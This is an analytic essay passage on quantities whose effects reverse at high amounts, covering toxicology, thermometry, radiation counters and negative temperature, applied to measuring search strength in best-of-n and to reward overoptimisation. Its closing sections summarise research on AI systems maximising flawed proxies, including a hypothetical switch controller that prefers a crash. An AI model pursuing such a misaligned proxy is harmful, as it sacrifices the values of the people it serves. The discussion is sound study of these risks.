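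A later repair cuts the curve at its turning point and applies Loewe's rule to each side. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Segmented Concentration Addition Method to Predict Mixture Hormesis*, tested it with two antibiotics that stimulate a luminous bacterium at low doses and inhibit it at high ones. The ordinary rule can't predict a mixture's peak if one drug's peak is even slightly higher than the other's, because no dose of the weaker drug produces an effect that large. Here the peaks were 36.9% and 37.1%, which left a gap in the ordinary rule's prediction, and joining the two sides closed that gap.

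In some of the mixtures, the antibiotics weakened each other, so each effect took a larger dose than predicted and the whole curve moved towards higher doses. The bacteria were less active than predicted at low doses, where the mixture stimulated them less, and more active than predicted at high doses, where it inhibited them less. The interaction had the same direction throughout when measured by dose, but someone who looked only at the activity might conclude that it had changed direction. Ge and colleagues expect the observed and predicted curves to cross like this in general, but say that more mixtures are needed to confirm this.

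### Essential nutrients

Zero intake is a safe starting point for a metal such as lead, which has no known benefit, but not for iron, zinc, copper, iodine or selenium, because people become ill from too little of these as well as too much. As intake of these nutrients grows, the risk to health therefore falls and then rises.

WHO's *Principles And Methods For The Assessment Of Risk From Essential Trace Elements* (2002) keeps daily intake as the scale and judges risk against an acceptable range. At the lower limit, about 2.5% of the population is at risk of deficiency, and at the upper limit, ideally, 2.5% is at risk of the mildest harm from excess. Neither limit is sharp, because people's needs and sensitivities differ, and for some elements one person's requirement can exceed another's tolerable intake.

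Toxicologists usually set a limit for a toxic substance by dividing the highest dose without observed harm by a safety margin, often 100. For a nutrient, this can put the limit below the amount people need. If people need 10 mg a day and the highest dose without observed harm is 50 mg, the limit would be 0.5 mg, and anyone who obeyed it would become deficient. WHO therefore accepts smaller margins for essential elements, and regulators have used margins below 10 for zinc.

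Setting a range also requires a common measure of harm, because a mild deficiency shouldn't count as much as liver damage. *Critical Review of Exposure and Effects* describes how researchers did this for copper. They ranked health effects by severity and fitted 208 data points for deficiency together with 207 for excess.

Nutrient intake still adds across sources. *Statement on the derivation of Health-Based Guidance Values* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2021) defines the upper level for a nutrient by total intake, which includes the amount naturally present in food and the amounts from additives, supplements and pesticide residues. Someone who gets 6 mg from food, 3 mg from a supplement and 1 mg from water has taken in 10 mg. The amount that reaches the tissues may not add in the same way, because the body absorbs less of many nutrients, or excretes more, when intake is high. The risks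 don't add, because 3 mg more can help a deficient person and harm someone near the upper level.

### Setting safe doses when a reversal is real

Regulators have a harder problem with chemicals that act like hormones, because some may do harm at low doses but not at higher ones. Suppose a chemical is harmful between 0.01 and 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, harmless at 10 and harmful again at 100. A study that tests only 10, 30 and 100 mg would find no harm at 10. Dividing that dose by 100 would give a "safe" dose of 0.1 mg, which is inside the harmful range. EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, acknowledged in material for a 2012 colloquium that regulators can't simply extrapolate from high doses to low ones if such reversals occur.

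In their opinion for EFSA, More and colleagues recommend first checking where the reversal occurs. If the curve turns only at high doses, the safe dose stays the same, because lower doses already determine it. If it turns at low doses, the next step depends on the effect:

- If the effect is itself a harm to the whole animal, assessors look for further experiments that support it and for a plausible mechanism. Where the low-dose effect is harmful, it sets the safe dose.
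- If the effect is an early change, such as a shift in a hormone level, assessors ask whether it leads to harm. If they can't tell, they may need more tests, with enough closely spaced low doses to reveal the shape of the curve.

More and colleagues applied this to two chemicals used in plastics. They found no clear sign of a reversal for bisphenol A (BPA). For the phthalate DEHP, they judged that a reversal in testosterone levels after birth was biologically plausible, but left its effect on the safe dose for further evaluation.

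Critics of the draft thought it dismissed reversals too easily. The Endocrine Society's *ES Comments on EFSA Draft NMDR Opinion* (2021) called the draft inaccurate and warned that its restrictive criteria would make it harder for regulators to protect health. The Food Packaging Forum (2021), a charity concerned with chemicals in packaging, objected that EFSA wanted a known mechanism before accepting a reversal, but didn't usually ask for one when harm simply rose with dose.

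The final opinion still says that assessors must understand the mechanism to judge whether a reversal in a direct harm is plausible. A stricter standard is partly justified, since few of the reversals reported in animals passed all six checkpoints, but that is mainly a reason to repeat experiments with more dose groups. A reversal that several laboratories reproduced would be good evidence even if nobody could explain it.

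The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more restrictive criterion, quoted in *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, under which an effect is relevant only if there is a clear dose–response, for example a larger dose causing a larger effect. *Evaluating adverse effects of environmental agents in food* objects that this confuses whether a chemical can do harm with how the harm depends on dose. Applied literally, the criterion would exclude every effect that weakens at higher doses, however often researchers had reproduced it. Positivity would then be a condition for admitting evidence, so no evidence could count against it.

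*Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives on Chemical Risk Assessment of Pesticides* defends the European approach, describing EFSA's criteria as practical and pointing out that a measurable response to a low dose isn't necessarily harmful. EFSA's later assessment of BPA, *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, suggests that the controversy persisted partly because few studies were designed to detect low-dose effects. The disagreement continues, according to *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health*.

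EFSA says in its website entry *non-monotonic dose-response curve* that it may use additional uncertainty factors when the evidence supports such effects. These factors lower the permitted dose, which protects people only if the new limit is below the harmful low doses. In the invented example, an extra factor of 5 would lower the limit from 0.1 to 0.02 mg, which is still harmful, but an extra factor of 20 would be enough.

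Neither side proposes to stop measuring doses in milligrams. They disagree about what the effects of one dose reveal about another.

### Water in a thermometer

Water has its smallest volume near 4 °C. University of Maryland's *WATER NEAR 4 DEGREES CELCIUS* (2014) demonstrates this with a quartz flask full of ice-cold water that opens into a narrow tube above it. As the water warms, its level in the tube falls until about 4 °C and then rises. Quartz hardly expands, so the change comes from the water. A glass flask would also expand, so the level would be lowest at a slightly higher temperature.

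Near 4 °C, the volume of water exceeds its minimum by an amount roughly proportional to (T − 4)², where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The water in a water-filled thermometer therefore stands at the same level at 0 °C and at about 8 °C.

Water at 0 °C and water at 8 °C give the same reading, but mixing reveals the difference. Equal amounts at 0 °C and 8 °C settle at about 4 °C and take up less space than they did separately. Two portions at 0 °C stay at 0 °C, and their total volume doesn't change. Swapping one temperature for the other therefore changes the result.

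Water in a thermometer stands at about the same level at 0 °C and 8 °C. But heat flows from the warmer water to the colder when they touch, and thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol or air all show 8 °C as hotter. Scientists therefore kept the concept of temperature, dropped the rule that a higher water level means hotter, and used other liquids or gases to measure temperatures near freezing.

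Choosing among those was harder, because thermometers that agree on the order can disagree on the numbers. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes the problem through the work of the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but give different readings in between. Finding out which liquid expands evenly seems to require a thermometer already known to be right.

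In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 °C, so Regnault had better reason to trust air thermometers.

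Agreement of this kind is necessary but not enough. Two identical water thermometers would always agree, yet both would give the same reading at 0 °C and 8 °C. A good thermometer must also give different readings at different temperatures, and checking this requires a second kind of evidence, such as the direction in which heat flows.

### Counters that read low in strong radiation

After a radiation counter detects a particle, it needs a short recovery time τ before it can detect another. In some counters, a particle that arrives during the recovery goes uncounted and also restarts the recovery. Such a counter registers a particle only if no other arrived in the preceding interval τ. If particles arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance of this is exp(−rτ), so the observed rate is

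m = r·exp(−rτ).

The slope of this curve is (1 − rτ)·exp(−rτ), which is zero at r = 1/τ. Beyond that peak, stronger radiation gives a lower reading. The table uses a recovery time of 100 microseconds, which puts the peak at 10,000 particles per second.

| True rate per second | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading per second | 905 | 3,679 | 2,052 | 337 |

Someone who trusts a falling reading could walk into dangerous radiation, believing that it is weakening. A reading of 2,000 could mean a true rate of about 2,600 or about 25,400. Adding a source of 5,000 particles per second would raise the reading to about 3,550 in the first case and lower it to about 1,450 in the second. Moving away from the source also distinguishes the two cases, because the reading rises at first if the true rate was past the point where the reading peaks.

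Physicists kept the true rate and stopped ranking sources by their readings. They did this because separate sources emit particles independently, so the true rates from two sources add up even when the readings don't, provided the sources and counter stay in place.

The two-source method uses this additivity to measure the recovery time. The experimenter takes a reading from each source alone and one from both together. Suppose two equal sources read 1,637 each and 2,681 together, all below the peak, with negligible background radiation. Without losses, the joint reading would be 3,274. For equal sources, the formula gives

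2m₁/m₁₂ = exp(rτ),

where m₁ is the reading for one source and m₁₂ the reading for both. Here the ratio is 1.221, so the true rate of each source is 1,637 × 1.221, or about 2,000 per second. Since ln 1.221 is about 0.2, τ is 0.2/2,000 seconds, or 100 microseconds.

This calculation assumes that true rates add, so it can't test that assumption without a third source. Three sources give seven readings: three alone, three in pairs and one with all three. The four unknowns are the three true rates and τ, which leaves three readings to check whether the formula and the addition of true rates fit the data.

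In other counters, a particle that arrives during the recovery goes uncounted but does not restart it. Their reading is r/(1 + rτ), which levels off but never falls. As with the average top score in best-of-n, each reading corresponds to only one amount, so a reading of m means the true rate is m/(1 − mτ). But near the limit of 1/τ, a small error in the reading becomes a large error in the calculated rate.

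### Temperatures below zero that are hotter than any above it

The last case is unusual because the misleading number is temperature itself. Physicists define absolute temperature T by how much a system's entropy S changes when its energy E increases:

1/T = dS/dE.

Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in. In most systems, more energy allows more arrangements, so adding energy raises the entropy and the temperature T is positive. But in a system of ten atomic spins, each with either low or high energy, there is one arrangement with no high-energy spins, 252 with five, and only 210 with six. Beyond the halfway point, adding energy lowers the entropy, and T becomes negative.

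For a large number of such spins, the share with high energy determines the temperature T. The table gives T in units of the energy gap divided by Boltzmann's constant.

| Share with high energy | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.46 | 2.47 | infinite | −2.47 | −0.46 |
| −1/T | −2.20 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 |

As energy increases, the temperature T rises to infinity, jumps to minus infinity and then climbs towards zero. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a state with negative T in 1951 by rapidly reversing the magnetic field on a crystal of lithium fluoride, which left most of the nuclear spins with high energy.

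Heat flows from bodies at negative temperature to bodies at positive temperature, so ranking these states by T would wrongly make the negative ones colder. If a small amount of energy q passes from body A to body B, the total entropy changes by q(1/T_B − 1/T_A). Heat flows in the direction that increases entropy, so it passes from A to B when −1/T_A is greater than −1/T_B. Physicists therefore kept T and redefined "hotter" to mean a larger −1/T, which leaves the order of positive temperatures unchanged. Under this definition, the spins get hotter whenever they gain energy.

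Some physicists reject negative temperatures. In 2014, Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued for an older definition of entropy, associated with Gibbs, based on the number of arrangements with at most a given energy. For the ten spins, this number rises from 638 at five high-energy spins to 848 at six. It can't fall as energy increases, so the temperature never becomes negative. Dunkel and Hilbert argued that this definition satisfies certain thermodynamic relations exactly, even in small systems.

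Daan Frenkel and Patrick Warren replied in 2015 that two bodies in thermal equilibrium can have different Gibbs temperatures. If most spins have high energy, the Gibbs temperature grows enormously with the number of spins. A large crystal and a small one with the same share of high-energy spins would therefore have very different temperatures, although no heat would flow between them on average. A ranking from cold to hot is meant to predict heat flow, and −1/T does that better, though Dunkel and Hilbert think that temperature need not predict heat flow.

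### Which of these quantities can be added

Doses of one substance, nutrient intakes and true particle rates can all be physically added. Someone can pour two doses together, eat two foods or place two sources beside a counter, and work out the combined amount without knowing its effect. Changing how these amounts are ranked therefore doesn't change how they add.

Temperature has no such operation, because joining two bodies averages their temperatures. The direction of heat flow only orders bodies from cold to hot. On the absolute scale it is meaningful to call one temperature twice another, but that ratio comes from the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. In the spin example, energy is the quantity that adds.

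| Case | Dose | Response | Ranking dropped | Number kept, and why | Does it add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormesis | Amount of a substance | Growth or light | A larger response means a larger dose | Dose, because a balance measures it independently | Yes for one substance; across substances only if one acts like a dilution of the other |
| Essential nutrients | Daily intake | Risk to health | More intake means more risk | Intake, because chemical analysis measures it in food and water | Yes, across all sources |
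| Hormone-like chemicals | Amount per kilogram of body weight | Harm | A lower dose is never more harmful | Dose, for the same reason as in hormesis | Yes for one substance |
| Water thermometer | Temperature | Water level | A higher level means hotter | Temperature, because heat flow and other thermometers give one order | No, heat flow gives only an order |
| Radiation counter | True particle rate | Reading | A higher reading means stronger radiation | True rate, because separate sources emit independently | Yes |
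| Negative temperature | Energy | T | A higher T means hotter | T, because entropy and energy define it; −1/T gives the order of heat flow | Energy adds, but T does not |

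## Should search keep its scalar and change its ranking?

When more of a substance or more radiation gave less of its effect, toxicologists kept the dose and physicists kept the true particle rate. Search could similarly keep a number for the amount of searching and stop ranking searches by their true outcomes. There are several ways to do this, as well as alternatives that keep the ranking. Five of these options can be compared using the example with a peak, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a candidate with score u has true value 12u²(1−u).

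| Draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power by score, in bits | 1.44 | 2.16 | 2.64 | 3.53 | 7.48 |
| Divergence from unselected candidates | 0 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 3.62 |
| Average true value | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

### Rank searches by their own score

A candidate with score u has a share 1−u of all candidates at or above it, so by Yudkowsky's measure it earns −log₂(1−u) bits. Averaged over the winners of n draws, this comes to

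(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) / ln 2.

The average always rises with n. Six draws earn 3.53 bits and one draw earns 1.44, although their true outcomes are equal. (The best of seven draws averages 3.74 bits by this formula. The earlier figure of 3 bits came from averaging the shares first and taking the logarithm afterwards.)

The number of draws is still the additive scale for this ranking. The bits only relabel the same order, and a single draw counts as 1.44 bits even though it involves no selection.

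If candidates are ranked by true value instead, a single draw still averages 1.44 bits, but a hundred draws average only about 0.16.

Keeping the scalar and changing the ranking fits badly when more search makes the searcher less likely to reach its own goal. In Pearl's game, a program that looks twelve moves ahead picks the winning move less often than one that looks one move ahead. A faulty score can't explain this, because winning is both the program's goal and the true outcome. A deeper search also doesn't reliably end with a higher estimate, since it is estimating different positions. Ranking depths by how well they serve the program's goal therefore still shows outcomes getting worse with more search.

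In machine translation, the option gives a clear ranking. Exact search always finds the most probable translation, so it ranks first, even though more than half of its translations were empty. That ranking is fair if the goal is to find probable text, but the people who ran the search were using it to translate.

### Other measures of optimisation

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of these differences by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The result then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can never happen. With three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 9 and 10, achieving the best gives 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with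 a utility of −1,000 raises this to 1.58 bits.

The same post examines John Wentworth's proposal to restate maximising utility as shortening a description of the world. This also gives a number of bits, but doubling every utility doubles the bits, and utilities have no natural unit. Scott Garrabrant suggested avoiding both problems by measuring the smallest divergence from the default that would achieve an expected utility at least as high. In the example, however, this measure is zero for six draws if utility means true value, and positive if it means score.

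So each of these measures needs someone to supply the goal. So does Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which averages reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) points out that their measure depends on a reward function supplied from outside, and proposes a standard reward function.

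Critics also object to the baseline. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure of how unlikely the result was partly measures the surroundings. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that someone who fully understood an optimiser would never find its results surprising, so the optimiser would seem to have no power. Another replied that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, which understanding the optimiser doesn't change.

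For best-of-n, the baseline is a single draw from the model, so it changes when the model does. If a new model's single draws are as good as the old model's best of a hundred, they still score only 1.44 bits against the new baseline.

People also disagree about whether the measure accounts for effort. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion, one participant argued that it already includes resources such as processor time and memory. That can be right only where using those resources affects the outcome being ranked, but the effort of making a hundred draws doesn't change the winning draw's score.

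### Treat the budget as a dose

A second option is to call the number of draws a dose and the true outcome a response. As with a drug, someone can measure the dose without knowing its effect. The sixth draw makes the response worse without making the dose smaller.

The number of draws also predicts how often a search will fail, which can be checked. Suppose a search succeeds if it finds a candidate with a score in the top 10%. Ten independent draws all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Two such batches both miss with probability 0.35², or 12%, the same as for twenty draws, so the logarithms of the miss rates add. If pooled batches miss much more often than this, the draws weren't independent and counting them overstates the amount of search. Coding agents would probably fail this check because their attempts build on earlier ones.

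Divergence is a worse measure of dose because it doesn't add when draws are pooled. The usual formula for it, ln n − (n−1)/n, is also only an upper bound when the same answer can come up more than once. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives an example in which a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 1.40 at ten draws and grows without limit.

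Divergence is even less suitable for comparing different methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning typically uses much more divergence than best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains that this difference is a poor guide to how much each method optimised, because some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimise.

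"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that in reinforcement learning, the square root of the divergence, d, might add up across successive rounds of training. The paper models the true score after one round as d(α − β ln d), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. If researchers split the same distance into k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each, the formula predicts a gain of βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a true score of 3.1, while four rounds of 2.5 cover the same total distance and give 7.3. The paper also predicts that the formula will break down if the rounds become too short.

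The main difficulty with measuring search as a dose is that there is no agreed exchange rate between draws, moves of lookahead and tokens of reasoning. All three can be measured in money or computing time, but neither measures their strength. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses two ways to compare models whose results depend on spending. One compares their scores at a fixed level of spending, and the other compares the spending each needs to reach a fixed score. If a new model needed, say, a third of the old model's spending at every score, that ratio would be an exchange rate. If the ratio varied with the score, the exchange rate would too. Similarly, two drugs can be measured on a single dose scale only if the ratio between equally effective doses is the same at every level of effect.

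Expenditure at a fixed score also doesn't show when more search lowers the score, because METR defines it as the smallest expenditure that reaches the target. In the example, a target of 1.10 takes two draws, but that figure doesn't show that five draws would miss it.

### Keep the outcome ranking below the peak

A third option is to keep ranking budgets by true outcome but exclude any past the peak. Here that leaves one draw and two draws, so the only sum allowed is 1 + 1 = 2. The sum 1 + 2 is excluded because three draws only tie with two.

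A later peak allows more pairs of budgets to be added, but the restriction remains awkward. If outcomes improve up to 64 draws, two teams with 40 draws each are within the limit, but their combined 80 draws exceed it. Of the 4,096 ordered pairs of budgets from 1 to 64, only 2,016 have a permitted sum. The rules of chess also limit the budget in a position with thirty legal moves, but the limit here depends on the scorer and the task, so replacing the scorer can change whether 40 and 40 can be added.

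This option suits someone who only wants to choose a budget, not someone who wants to study excessive search.

### Change how searches combine

Draws can also be nested instead of pooled. Each of m candidates is the winner of its own best-of-n search, and the same scorer picks the best of these m winners, which is the best of all n×m draws. Since log(n×m) = log n + log m, the additive scale for this operation is log n, and best-of-one has a value of zero.

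*BOND* (2024) uses nesting to train language models. It trains a model to imitate the winners of best-of-two, then draws candidates from the new model and repeats. If every imitation were perfect, ten rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 draws from the original model.

Ranking searches by outcome still violates monotonicity when searches are combined by nesting. Two draws rank above one, with outcomes of 1.20 and 1.00. Nesting each inside a best-of-three search turns two draws into six and one into three, and the order reverses, with six draws at 1.00 and three at 1.20.

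The same happens with a soft form of selection that multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(k·score). Doing this twice adds the two values of k, so k is additive, although its size depends on the units of the score. Adding 2 to k raises the average true value from 1.00 to 1.12 when k starts at 0, but lowers it from 1.12 to 1.05 when k starts at 3.

Outcomes do improve when someone who can see true value chooses between the scorer's winners from separate batches. With two batches of six, the average true value is 1.32 by numerical integration, compared with 0.69 when the scorer chooses from all twelve draws. Each further batch raises the average, so the number of batches is an additive scale for the outcome ranking. This method requires a reliable judge of the true outcome, which people who rely on a scorer usually don't have.

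### Report two numbers

The last option replaces the single amount of search with two numbers, the score reached and the true outcome. In the example, one draw gives (1.44 bits, 1.00) and six draws give (3.53 bits, 1.00), so the pair distinguishes two budgets that have the same outcome.

We can also use two numbers to compare methods that have no common budget. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true score against proxy score than when they plotted it against divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same true score, but it peaked at a higher true score.

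If one search has a higher score but a worse outcome than another, neither ranks above the other overall. Someone has to decide whether the score or the outcome matters for the purpose at hand. Scores from different scorers also aren't comparable, and measuring the true outcome can take a lot of resources.

### Is a worse outcome a sign of weaker search?

The best argument for separating strength from outcome is that the outcome can change when nothing about the search does. Suppose three people look at the same ten draws and the same winner. For the first, a candidate's true value is its score u, so the search raised the average from 0.50 to 0.91. For the second, it is 12u²(1−u), and the search lowered the average from 1.00 to 0.77. For the third, it is 1−u, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.09. The three disagree about whether the search had the right aim, but it would be odd to say that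 the search was strong for one of them and weak for another.

The argument doesn't carry over to lookahead in Pearl's game. Everyone agrees that the program should win, but searching deeper makes it choose worse moves. Depth here measures effort, and more effort makes winning less likely.

The main argument against separation is that it can make "more search is more power" true by definition. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser as a process whose expected target value never falls as its power k increases, and which concentrates on the best states as k grows without limit. Under this definition, no experiment could show that more power made an optimiser worse at its own target, because if a program's results get worse with depth, depth doesn't count as its power.

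The definition also doesn't make k an amount. It still holds if we replace k with k². It also holds for a process that jumps to the best state at any power above zero, where powers of 0.1 and 1,000 have the same effect.

A new definition can be informative if the redefined quantity predicts something beyond what it was redefined to fit. Physicists could redefine "hotter" by −1/T because that order predicts which way heat flows. In best-of-n, the number of independent draws also predicts the scores of pooled batches, whether or not high scores are desirable. Reasoning length doesn't seem to predict anything comparable, because models can use extra tokens in such different ways. The case for keeping the scalar is therefore strong for best-of-n but weak for search in general.

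### When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Separating strength from outcome still leaves open the question of when pursuing one damages the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this question in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), using a model where the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility rises with every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources prevent all the features from being high at once.

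Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) restates their results and disputes what those results show. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it omits falls to its lowest possible value. Otherwise, someone could take resources from an omitted feature and use them to raise one that the proxy counts.

In Neth's example, the features x and y can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25, while the best possible is 6.64. Whether this makes things worse depends on the starting point. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when starting from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 when starting from (2, 2).

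Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the affordable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every proxy, maximising it can push true utility down to any level, however low, provided that some omitted feature is allowed to fall far enough. Neth raises two objections:

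- Features may not be able to fall that far. The example is compact, but starting from (2, 2) nothing gets worse, because y can't go below zero.
- Compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both are true, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they started. The condition holds at (3, 3), where maximising the proxy does make things worse, and fails at (2, 2), where it does not.

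Actual Balance requires very little measurement of outcomes. Neth proves that it is unaffected by any relabelling of utility that preserves the order of states, whereas compactness requires utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

The model has no measure of optimization strength, however. Neth illustrates the problem with a curve of value against "optimization power", but the proof only assumes a sequence of states that ends up at the proxy's maximum, and doesn't specify the size of each step. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run, so we can't use them to tell whether a hundred draws is too many.

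### What "stronger optimisers are more dangerous" leaves out

Once strength and outcome are separate quantities, this claim is no longer true by definition. It is a claim about a response curve, so it needs a target, a range of strengths and a point of comparison. In the example with the peak, four draws give a worse outcome than three, but the search is worse than a random candidate only beyond six draws.

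The claim also needs a reason to expect a bad target. Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The system agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1. If it starts with all four equally likely and uses the soft selection rule, average human value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10, and approaches zero as k increases further.

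They prove that such targets exist even under strict conditions. In their model of a continuous world, a target can agree closely with human values almost everywhere and still have its maximum at the worst possible state. Including every feature people care about doesn't guarantee safety either, because a system can weigh those features differently than people do. A restaurant system that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. But the proofs show only that harmful targets exist. Cross and colleagues say the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one, and a claim about actual danger needs that probability.

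Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to supplying the missing conditions. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Random behaviour is fairly safe, but competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is usually disastrous. They prove that avoiding disaster then requires the goal to contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a goal with very little of this information can beat uninformed behaviour if the pressure to pursue it is weak enough.

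How worrying the first result is depends on the numbers. If the safety threshold is a value of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, a small file. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive because they think identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. The proof also assumes that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about the others. They relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would probably remain very large.

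"Stronger" can mean more search by the same system or a more capable system, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, more optimisation eventually lowered the true score, but the decline didn't start earlier with a larger model, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about capable systems in general.
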